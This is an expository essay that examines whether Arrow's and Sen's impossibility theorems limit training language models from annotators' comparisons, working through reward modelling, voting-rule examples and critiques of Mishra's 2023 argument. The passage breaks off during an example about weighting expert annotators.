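# Whether Arrow's and Sen's impossibility theorems apply to annotators who judge AI outputs

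## How human feedback trains a model, and what Arrow and Sen proved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Arrow's and Sen's theorems belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences can be combined into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1951, and the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen published his in 1970. Each set out a few conditions that a reasonable method of collective decision should meet and proved that no method can meet all of his conditions at once.

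Arrow and Sen were thinking of a society whose members rank the outcomes they will live with. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied both theorems to RLHF, and writers on AI have since disagreed about whether people who compare a model's responses are in the same position as Arrow's voters. The answer depends on exactly what the theorems' conditions require and on what happens at each stage of training.

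### Training on one prompt

The developer starts with a reference model, which has already learned to write from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. The developer gives it a prompt, such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and samples several responses. Suppose there are three. The Yes response argues that eating meat is wrong, the No response argues that it is fine, and the balanced response sets out the main positions without giving a verdict. Annotators, the people who compare responses for the developer, see two of the three at a time and mark the better one, often by a stated criterion such as helpfulness. Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses at once and then break the ranking into pairs.

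The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each prompt-response pair one number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it this way for a prompt x and two responses y and y′, where P is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ and r is the reward:

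P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and the chance for the higher-reward response approaches 1 as the gap grows. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the balanced response to the Yes response. The balanced response's reward must then be about 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. If 80% prefer the balanced response to the No response, that gap is about 1.39. The reward for Yes must therefore be about 0.54 higher than the reward for No, which implies that 63% of annotators prefer Yes to No. If annotators split differently on that pair, no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages.

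Training seeks the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. In practice it minimises the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises relative to the other's. The reward model is normally one large neural network used for all prompts, so it also scores responses that no annotator has seen.

The last stage changes the model itself. A policy is the model's rule for answering, which gives for every prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer adjusts the policy to maximise

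average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how cheap it is to move. If the developer could choose the probabilities freely for each prompt, the best policy would multiply the reference model's probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

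Suppose the reference model gives the Yes, balanced and No responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With the rewards above and β = 1, the trained policy gives them about 38%, 53% and 9%. With the same annotator labels but β = 3, it gives them about 11%, 88% and 1%. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability, which magnifies any error in the reward model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which is designed to reach the same best policy but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

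This procedure doesn't record why the annotators split 70 to 30. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF assumes one true reward function, which people's choices reflect apart from noise. On that assumption, the 30% who preferred the Yes response made something like a measurement error. If they instead hold a different view of what a good answer is, fitting one reward to everybody's labels is, as Halpern and colleagues put it, a form of preference aggregation, which Arrow studied in general.

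### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's problem begins with a fixed set of alternatives for people to rank, such as candidates or policies. In welfare economics, the alternatives are social states, which are complete descriptions of an outcome, including how much each person works and what each person receives. Each person's ranking may contain ties, but it must be complete (for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z). A profile is a list of these rankings, one per person. A social ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of the same alternatives that represents the group. Arrow asked which rules turn profiles into social orderings.

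Rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. Arrow left intensity out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

The Marquis de Condorcet saw in 1785 that the obvious rule for combining people's rankings, letting the majority decide each pair of alternatives, can fail to produce an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which one third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the remaining third ranks z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, which is called a majority cycle. Each person's ranking is coherent, but whichever alternative the group picks, there is another that two thirds of its members prefer.

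Earlier writers had mostly responded by proposing and comparing particular voting methods. Arrow started from the properties that one might want a method to have, and asked which methods have them. In the form that has become canonical, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
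- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then society strictly prefers x to y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, then society ranks x against y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer.

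Arrow proved that for a finite group of people and three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all five. (Two alternatives are a different matter, and there May's theorem of 1952 picks out majority rule as the only method with a short list of attractive properties.)

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a result for every combination of preferences people might have over one fixed set of alternatives. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations of rankings, or profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because the designer of a rule doesn't yet know what people want. He was willing to relax it where something is already known about their preferences. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, nobody will want a smaller slice, so the rule need not cover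 profiles in which someone does.

The Borda count shows how a rule can violate independence. Each voter gives the most points to a top choice, one fewer to the next, and so on, and the totals determine the social ordering. The entry on social choice theory describes an election in which fifteen voters rank four alternatives, x, y, z and w, giving 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. At first z beats x by 52 points to 51. Then one voter changes her ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z, and x beats z by 52 to 51. The social ordering of x and z has reversed, even though she still prefers x to z and nobody else has changed anything. Independence forbids this reversal. It is a condition on how the rule's results compare across two profiles, the actual one and one that might have been.

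The independence condition also has less intuitive support than its name suggests. Critics have pointed out that the "irrelevant" alternatives include options that voters can actually choose. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would require the social ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore how voters ranked either of them against Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

The five conditions conflict only when all are required together, and any four are easy to satisfy. Pairwise majority voting violates only social ordering, and the Borda count violates only independence. Copying one person's ranking, with a fixed rule for breaking that person's ties, violates only non-dictatorship. A rule that gives the same ordering whatever people think violates only weak Pareto. Majority voting satisfies the other four conditions if the domain is restricted to profiles in which an odd number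 of people rank alternatives that lie along a common line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

The standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive over x against y if society prefers x to y whenever every member does, whatever anyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive over every pair. Any group that is decisive over every pair and has at least two members can be split into two parts, G and H. Suppose people's preferences follow Condorcet's pattern, so that G ranks x above y above z, H ranks y above z above x, and everyone else ranks z above x above y. All of G and H prefer y to z, so society does too. If society prefers x to z, G has prevailed on that pair against everybody else. If it does not, transitivity puts y above x, and H has prevailed on that pair against everybody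 else. By independence, the part that prevailed must win the same pair in every profile where each person ranks those two alternatives the same way. A further short argument, which brings in another alternative and uses Pareto and transitivity again, extends this result to all pairs and to cases where the others are not opposed. So every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Because the population is finite, repeating the argument eventually leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

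### Ranking the alternatives or only choosing one

An election needs only a winner, not a complete ranking of the candidates. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from the preferences of many people, calls a rule that ranks all the alternatives a social welfare function and a rule that picks a single one a social choice function. Arrow's theorem, as stated above, does not apply directly to a rule that only picks, because the conditions of social ordering and independence both refer to a social ranking, which such a rule never produces. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a winner, or even a set of acceptable alternatives. That theorem requires extra or reworded conditions.

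Arrow's own formulation suggests requiring the rule to choose from any menu, meaning any subset of the alternatives that might be available. Independence then means that the choice from a menu depends only on how people rank the items on it. This alone does not lead to an impossibility. A Borda count recalculated for each menu, using only the items on it, satisfies independence, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

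Conitzer and colleagues use an example to illustrate how voting methods disagree, and it also shows what goes wrong with that rule. Of 23 voters, 4 rank the alternatives a, b, c; 4 rank them a, c, b; 9 rank them b, c, a; 4 rank them c, a, b; and 2 rank them c, b, a. With 2, 1 and 0 points by rank, c wins with 25 points against 24 for b and 20 for a. If a, the last-placed alternative, is removed, b wins because 13 voters prefer it to c and only 10 prefer c. The group picks c when a is available and b when it is not, and no single ordering of the three alternatives could produce both choices.

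Recovering Arrow's result this way requires consistency across menus, meaning that the group must always choose the highest available item in one fixed ordering. This requirement is harder to justify for a group than for a single person, and James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow replied in his second edition that the outcome should not depend on the path by which a group reaches it. Charles Plott later made this idea precise. If a committee divides a long menu into shorter ones, chooses from each and then chooses among the items it picked, the way it divided the menu should not affect the final choice.

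Plott's requirement is weaker than a full ordering because strict social preference has to be transitive but social ties don't. This allows a few more rules, though not attractive ones. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, every one of them is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some set of people gets its way when its members agree, and each member can block a strict social preference that goes against his own. The set can include everybody, in which case x ranks strictly above y only when everyone prefers it, and Condorcet's three groups end in a three-way tie.

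Another route keeps to a single menu and requires the rule to select exactly one winner in every profile. Independence then has to constrain winners directly. If x wins in one profile and y wins in another, at least one person must have changed how he ranks x against y. Combined with unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition (which now means that y cannot win if everybody prefers x), this brings the theorem back, because such a rule implies a social ordering. To compare x with y, move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping their order within each ranking, and see which one wins. These comparisons can never form a cycle, because when any three alternatives are at the top, the rule must select a winner, and that winner must beat each of the other two in their separate contests. The resulting ordering satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator, whose favourite always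 wins.

The best-known theorem about choosing a winner replaces Arrow's independence condition with the requirement that no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, working separately in the 1970s, proved that any rule that meets this requirement and allows at least three alternatives to win is a dictatorship. Arrow's original argument did not address honest voting.

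### Sen's theorem

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) addresses a different worry, the common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. Some matters seem to be a person's own business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether someone sleeps on her right side or her left. If two social states differ only in which side she sleeps on, society should rank them as she does, however many people prefer otherwise.

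Sen's conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Weak Pareto, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have at least one pair of alternatives over which they are decisive in both directions. If the person prefers x to y, so does society, and if the person prefers y to x, so does society.

No rule meets all three conditions and always leaves the group with a best available alternative. Sen required only that two people have one protected pair each, because assuming so little liberty makes the result stronger. A believer in personal freedom would want everyone to have far more protected pairs than that.

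Sen's example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three social states: the prude reads the novel, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy seeing the prude made to read it, and he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

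Each man gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude prefers that nobody read it, and the lewd man prefers to read it. Society therefore ranks the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the Pareto condition requires society to rank the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society selects, it ranks another one higher.

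The two protected pairs in this story share the alternative "nobody reads it", but the conflict can also arise when the pairs share no alternative. Let one person be decisive over x and y, and another over z and w. The first ranks the four alternatives w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The social ranking must then put x above y because the first person does, y above z because both do, z above w because the second person does, and w above x because both do.

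Arrow's and Sen's impossibility theorems have less in common than their shared label suggests. Sen's theorem does not use independence. It also requires only that social preferences contain no cycles, rather than that they form a complete and transitive ordering, so the distinction between ranking and choosing matters much less for it. Sen instead assumes that the choice between certain alternatives is for particular people to decide.

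It also needs people with views about that business. The Stanford chapter calls a preference nosy if it concerns outcomes that affect other people, and both men's rankings are nosy. If their preferences were self-regarding, each would care only about whether he himself read the book. The prude would want not to read it, and the lewd man would want to read it. Both would then prefer the lewd man's reading to the prude's, so the Pareto condition would not conflict with the two protected choices, and the lewd man would get the book. Sen's rule can't depend on people having such preferences, because unrestricted domain requires it to work for every possible set of rankings.

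## The 2023 argument that the theorems limit training from human feedback

Writers on AI discussed Arrow's theorem several years before Mishra applied it to RLHF. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, treated it as an obstacle to building AI systems that continually gather people's ethical preferences and combine them into decisions. He quoted Prasad, who had argued in 2018 that alignment needs social choice theory because people disagree about ethical values. Gabriel also considered having people debate and vote on the principles a system should follow, though he warned that the same paradoxes might recur when people chose a voting method. Following Sen, he doubted that anyone would find a perfect method, and he called the crafting of rules an art.

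Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gave Arrow's theorem less weight. He traced it to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's, and that people need an incentive to report honestly. (The second constraint comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not Arrow's.) He worried more about theorems in population ethics, which show that no ranking of populations of different sizes and levels of welfare can satisfy several strong ethical intuitions at once. These theorems would apply even to a single evaluator with no other views to combine. He argued that learning from human feedback does not avoid them, because the same conflicts appear in human supervisors' pairwise choices.

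Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, asked whether any voting rule would let a group of annotators train a model through RLHF while treating every annotator and every user the same. He noted that real annotators often do not resemble users, and that about half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. But he set that problem aside and assumed a representative group, so that any remaining difficulty would have to come from combining the annotators' views.

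### Annotators as voters

The alternatives in Mishra's model are trajectory segments, a term from reinforcement learning for a stretch of what a system observes and does. For a language model, a segment is a series of prompts together with the model's answers, and the shortest possible segment is one prompt with one answer. Each annotator i has a personal reward function r_i, which gives every prompt-answer pair a number. The annotator prefers one segment to another of the same length when its numbers add up to more:

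r_i(p₁, a₁) + … + r_i(pₖ, aₖ) > r_i(p′₁, a′₁) + … + r_i(p′ₖ, a′ₖ)

If an annotator scores the two answers in one conversation 3 and 1, and the two answers in another 2 and 4, the totals are 4 and 6, so the annotator prefers the second conversation. Any set of totals can be ordered from highest to lowest, so every annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of all the segments.

Mishra then defines an aggregation function that combines these rankings into one collective ranking. This is Arrow's framework, with annotators in place of voters and segments in place of social states. He lists the conditions of weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives, transitivity and non-dictatorship, and leaves unrestricted domain implicit. Arrow's theorem therefore applies whenever there are three or more segments.

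Mishra's model discards the annotators' personal rewards and passes only their rankings to the aggregation function, so it loses the information that one annotator cares a great deal about a choice and another hardly at all. In the same month, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, made the milder claim that impossibility theorems prevent any technique for optimising preferences from meeting every fairness criterion at once. They also mentioned a possible way out, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, which is to assume that different people's utilities can be meaningfully compared. Ordinary RLHF would need more information to do this, because a label that marks the better of two responses does not record how much better the annotator thought it was.

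### Three responses and a majority cycle

Mishra illustrates the problem with three segments, here called a, b and c. His annotators fall into three groups:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | a | b | c |
| 45% | b | c | a |
| 25% | c | a | b |

The first and third groups, together 55%, prefer a to b. The first and second, together 75%, prefer b to c. The second and third, together 70%, prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle, like Condorcet's but with groups of unequal size.

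Annotators could hold the rankings in this profile without being confused. Suppose that a, b and c are the Yes, balanced and No responses to the question about eating meat. The first group leans towards Yes. The second wants balance but prefers No to Yes. The third wants a verdict, preferably No, and would rather read a Yes than a balanced response. Majority voting avoids cycles if the options can be placed along a line so that no group ranks the middle one last. The third group ranks the balanced response last, so it can't go in the middle. Neither can Yes or No, because each is also some group's last choice.

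Mishra uses the profile to show that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, selects b with 45%. A runoff eliminates c, which has the fewest first choices, and then compares a with b. The 25% who liked c best prefer a to b, so a wins by 55% to 45%. Mishra reverses these results in his text, writing that plurality selects a and that a majority rule based on ranked choices selects b. The captions of his two tables also appear to be swapped, since the one for plurality is above the full rankings and the one for majority rule is above first choices alone. These errors don't affect his point that two developers could collect the same opinions from the same annotators and still train their models towards different responses because they counted those opinions differently.

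His first of two policy proposals, that developers should disclose the voting rule they use, follows from this disagreement between rules. He suggests putting the rule in the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. He would prefer all developers to agree on a single rule, though he admits that it is not obvious how they could. The case for disclosure does not depend on Arrow's theorem, because the example alone shows that the choice of rule can change the result, which would be true even if one of the rules met all of Arrow's conditions.

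Disclosing to outsiders how annotators' views were weighed would not be simple, because developers who use standard RLHF pool the comparisons and fit a reward model to them instead of holding an explicit vote. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation when annotators differ. A developer would have to explain which responses the annotators compared, how often each annotator contributed and how the training used the labels.

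### Whether any acceptable rule remains

Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that no unique voting rule can be used to train a model through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. He takes respecting those norms to mean treating each annotator equally. The phrase "no unique rule" could mean that no rule is good enough, or that several are and nothing singles one out. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, which doesn't establish either reading. Whether a rule is still good enough depends on how much the broken condition matters.

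A rule can easily treat annotators equally. Social choice theorists call this property anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two annotators swap their rankings. Plurality voting and runoffs both have it. Mishra rightly observes in a footnote that non-dictatorship is a weak demand, because a rule that gave all the power to two annotators would satisfy it, and that a truly democratic rule would give everyone the same weight. Arrow's theorem does allow rules that meet this stronger demand, but they must fail another of its conditions.

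Ranked pairs, a rule that Conitzer and colleagues describe, can violate independence. It resolves a cycle of three by dropping the narrowest majority. In Mishra's profile that is the 55% for a over b, and what remains ranks b first, c second and a third. If the 45% group changes its ranking from b, c, a to b, a, c, then a beats c by 75% to 25% and still beats b by 55% to 45%. There is no longer a cycle, and the rule ranks a first, b second and c third. The collective ranking of a and b has reversed because some annotators moved c below a, although every annotator still compares a with b as before.

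Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. The condition has some practical appeal for a developer, because annotators see only a few of the responses that a model could give. If the order of two responses can depend on a third, the choice of which responses to show can affect the outcome, even when the developer does not intend it to. But the information about c seems relevant in the original profile, because seventy per cent of the annotators prefer c to a, which is some reason to hesitate before giving them a.

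Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra's application of the theorem in a footnote but draw a different lesson from Arrow. In their view, a rule that combines rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with a veto only by weakening the independence condition, and doing so makes many methods available. The task is then to work out which narrower conditions matter for a given purpose.

One of Conitzer and colleagues' candidates is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-duplicate of one option not affect whether some other option wins. They imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52% for the Chinese one and 48% for the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, plurality voting gives each floor 26% and the Indian restaurant wins. They think this requirement could matter a good deal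 for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical responses.

This is closer to how social choice theorists have come to use Arrow's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sen has promoted a "possibilist" interpretation of the field, in which Arrow's method of stating conditions precisely has perhaps had more influence than his impossibility result. The typical theorem in this tradition identifies a set of plausible conditions that exactly one rule satisfies. May's theorem about majority rule with two alternatives is an early example. So theorists can often single out one rule if they first decide which properties they care about.

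### Whether every user is misaligned

Mishra's broadest claim is that any AI agent built using RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He bases it on Sen's theorem, which he illustrates with two annotators who disagree about how a model should describe a political party. He concludes that developers should build several models, each aligned with a particular group's preferences, instead of one model aligned with everybody.

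Sen's theorem concerns rules that have to work for every possible profile. A rule can fail because of a single profile, and the people who actually use a model may have preferences quite different from those in that profile. The conflict in Sen's example, for instance, depended on both men having nosy preferences. If everybody wants the same response to every prompt, a model can satisfy all of them, which is consistent with both theorems.

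Arrow's theorem supplies another counterexample. A rule that always copies one annotator's ranking violates only Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, and in Mishra's model the result would suit that annotator perfectly. Training a model this way is unattractive, but it does not leave every user misaligned.

Every user of a widely used model may still dislike something about it, since people disagree about so much, but showing this would require evidence about what users actually want. Mishra distinguishes Arrow's theorem from the obvious fact that a democratic decision leaves some minority unhappy, but he comes close to conflating the two in his conclusion about misaligned users.

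### How later writers have used the argument

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, cite Mishra for an even stronger version of the claim, that Arrow's theorem can be used to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and human supervisors equally. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their work, which uses anonymity to test whether a neural network favours particular voters. Plurality voting and the Borda count, two of the rules they study, satisfy anonymity.

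Hornischer and Terzopoulou's experiments suggest a more modest use of the theorem. They trained neural networks to reproduce the results of known voting rules, and found that networks which did so accurately could still violate anonymity badly. They then trained networks to satisfy the conditions themselves as well as possible, since Arrow's theorem rules out satisfying them all perfectly. These networks arrived at new rules that satisfied the conditions about as well as the established rules, and often better. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also cite an earlier result that, with three voters and three alternatives, a rule that treats voters equally satisfies independence only between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time.

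*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes Mishra's paper as directly applying social choice conditions to RLHF, and argues that such conditions need adjusting first. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because the properties worth having depend on the decision. For example, an election has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. They therefore restate unanimity in terms of scores. If everyone in the population the annotators are drawn from would prefer one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response's reward should be higher by more than that margin, whether or not an annotator has compared the two.

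By 2026 some writers were invoking the theorem more cautiously. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses it only as "conceptual motivation". She accepts that its formal conditions do not transfer directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of discrete alternatives and RLHF optimises a continuous reward. She still takes from it that nobody can combine differing preferences in a value-neutral way. That seems a fair reading, since every rule gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions and somebody has to choose which.

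Her main illustration, however, does not depend on Arrow's theorem. She supposes that 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and argues that a model trained on their combined preferences will be direct and will serve the minority poorly. Majority voting between two alternatives satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, so the minority's complaint, though serious, is about being outvoted rather than about a violation of those conditions.

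### The assumptions that critics can deny

All of this assumes, as Mishra does, that annotators can be treated as voters. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept Arrow's theorem and still deny that it limits RLHF.

Mishra assumes that labels reveal preferences. But developers often ask annotators which response better meets a stated criterion, and Conitzer and colleagues say these answers are judgements, though people often call them preferences. Lambert and colleagues say that annotators generally receive detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise. A label might therefore reflect what the developer asked for more than what the annotator wants. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no settled view, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed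 highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Mishra also assumes that every annotator ranks the same set of alternatives. Dai and Fleisig point out that in practice each annotator sees a small sample from an unlimited range of possible responses, and only a few annotators see any given response. It is also not entirely clear what the alternatives are. Mishra's segments contain prompts as well as answers, so his annotators must be able to rank an answer to one question against an answer to another, whereas real annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Conitzer and colleagues consider several other possibilities, including all the responses a model could give to a prompt, probability distributions over those responses, and the possible settings of the network's parameters.

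Finally, Mishra treats the collective ranking as though it determined one outcome for everyone, the way an election gives all voters the same president. But a language model answers millions of separate requests, and the person who receives an answer is usually not one of the annotators whose labels helped shape it.

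## What an annotator's label expresses: a preference, a judgement or the developer's standard

The simplest argument that annotators are not voters is that they are doing a job. A developer pays them to say which of two responses better meets the developer's criteria. Other people will read what the trained model writes, and the choice of response makes little difference to the annotators' own lives. Similarly, an exam board hires examiners to mark essays by one mark scheme. If two examiners give the same essay different marks, the board wants to know which mark fits the scheme and doesn't need a fair compromise between them. The board can also let the chief examiner overrule all the examiners without wronging them. On this view, nobody owes annotators the kind of fairness that Arrow's conditions describe.

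No single writer makes the reply in quite this form. Conitzer and colleagues, who regard labels as judgements by stated criteria, distinguish the evaluators who give feedback from the stakeholders whom the system will affect. But they don't conclude that social choice theory is irrelevant. They suggest that a developer who can't ask every stakeholder choose evaluators whose feedback would lead to roughly the same result as asking everyone, perhaps with the methods that governments use to select citizens' assemblies. They leave open whether democratic norms, such as giving everyone's input the same weight, apply to evaluators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, but still treats them as useful warnings.

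### Arrow's voters can judge on other people's behalf

The claim that annotators don't receive the responses they compare is the weaker part of the reply, because Arrow never required people to rank outcomes by what they themselves would get. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that preceded his book, lets each person rank social states "by whatever standards he deems relevant". A believer in equality might rank them by how equally they distribute income. Arrow called a ranking based on a person's own consumption his tastes, and a ranking that also includes his general standards of equity his values. He thought values were more relevant to social welfare, but admitted that the line between the two is blurred, since someone who enjoys looking at a neighbour's well-kept lawn feels much the same pleasure as he takes in his own.

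Arrow also considered the objection that some preferences concern matters that are none of a person's business, such as the nosy preferences that cause the trouble in Sen's example. He agreed that, intuitively, not every preference ought to count, but he held that deciding which ones count is itself a value judgement. His formal framework gave him no way to distinguish a landowner's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. So the theorem also covers the ranking of an annotator who thinks that strangers ought to receive the balanced response to the question about eating meat.

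Calling a label a judgement doesn't exempt it from Arrow's theorem either. In 1977 Sen distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgements about what would be good for society. Gravel et al., in *Consistency between taste*, equate this with Arrow's distinction between tastes and values. Sen's complaint was that Arrow's framework is inadequate for combining interests, where it matters how much each person gains or loses. If annotators offer judgements, as a critic might say, this complaint doesn't apply to them.

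But a judgement in Sen's sense is still the judge's own view, whereas an examiner applies somebody else's mark scheme. Arrow's individuals choose their own standards and rank social states by how desirable they find them. An annotator might privately think the Yes response is better and still choose the balanced one, because the developer has instructed her to prefer balance on contested moral questions. Her label then reflects neither her tastes nor her values, and this is the stronger part of the reply.

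Even so, Arrow's theorem applies mathematically to any list of complete and transitive rankings, whatever they represent. Conitzer and colleagues mention work in the philosophy of science in which the "voters" are theoretical virtues, each of which ranks rival theories differently. They suggest that ethical principles could likewise serve as the voters when ranking a model's outputs. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat RLHF itself as voting, in which the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, determines the voting rule. On that account, a developer who pools conflicting labels has adopted a voting rule, whether or not the annotators think of themselves as voters.

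Arrow's theorem is a problem only for someone who has a reason to want all five of its conditions. An exam board has little reason to want non-dictatorship and loses nothing by giving it up. Whether the same is true of a developer depends on why it consults annotators.

### Three reasons for following a label

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. In the second, evidence, their labels give the designers independent reason to believe something about the world or about what some community thinks. In the third, authority, annotators have some right to settle a question because they represent the wider population. Their labels then give the designers a reason to act, whether or not anyone can show that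 the labels are correct.

Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer the balanced response about eating meat to the Yes response. If the annotators are extending the developer's policy, about 70% of them have probably read it correctly and the rest have misread it. If the developer has sampled the public to learn what it thinks, the 70% is the finding. If the annotators have authority, the balanced response has won a vote. The Bradley-Terry model gives the balanced response the same lead in reward in all three cases.

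Coyne does not test Arrow's conditions against these roles, but the roles have fairly clear implications for them.

### Annotators who stand in for the developer

Under extension, the developer's view is meant to prevail. Coyne holds that a developer who thinks its annotators are wrong has no reason not to overrule them.

A developer that always imposes its own ranking is a dictator in Arrow's sense only if that ranking is one of the inputs to the rule. In that case, the rule satisfies weak Pareto. If only the annotators' rankings are inputs, the rule violates weak Pareto, because the developer will sometimes reject a response that every annotator prefers. Either way, the rule violates one of Arrow's conditions, but the developer had no reason to want that condition.

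Independence of irrelevant alternatives has little justification here either. If an annotator ranks a response that plainly breaks the policy above two others, the developer has some reason to discount the annotator's view of those two as well. Under independence, the rule can't use that mistake when it ranks the two. Unrestricted domain matters less than it did for Arrow, because the developer can choose annotators who tend to agree with it. If each annotator is more likely than not to order any given pair as the developer would, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority in a large enough group will almost certainly reproduce the developer's ranking. A majority cycle is therefore very unlikely if the developer's ranking is coherent. Only social ordering keeps its full appeal, since a developer presumably wants a coherent policy.

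"The developer" is usually a company, though, and its members may disagree. Coyne says a pipeline of this kind can treat the designers' preferences as relatively homogeneous, which seems fair for a small research team. In a large firm, lawyers, safety researchers and product managers may want different policies, and each may have some claim to a say in the decision. Arrow's theorem could then limit how the company chooses its policy, even if it doesn't apply to how the company pools its annotators' labels.

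Coyne's main historical example of extension is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its designers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and explained that they had written the labelling instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also screened candidates for agreement with their own judgements. One test had a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement, and in another the designers scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI did not deprive candidates of a vote when it rejected them for disagreeing with its researchers.

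If extension is the right description, complaints about unrepresentative annotators are, as Coyne puts it, "simply misplaced". That includes Mishra's point about the nationalities of OpenAI's annotators. Users may still object to the standard those annotators applied, but they would be objecting to OpenAI's choice of standard.

### Annotators whose labels are evidence

When a question has a right answer, the developer should want the rule that finds it most often, and that rule can give annotators very unequal weight. Suppose five annotators judge which of two medication doses is correct, and each dose is equally likely to be correct beforehand. One annotator is a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time. The other four are each right 60% of the time, and all five make errors independently. A majority vote finds the correct dose about 79% of the time, while following the pharmacist alone finds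 it 90% of the time. No weighting of the five can do better, because even when all four others disagree with the pharmacist, the odds favour her answer by 9 to about 5.

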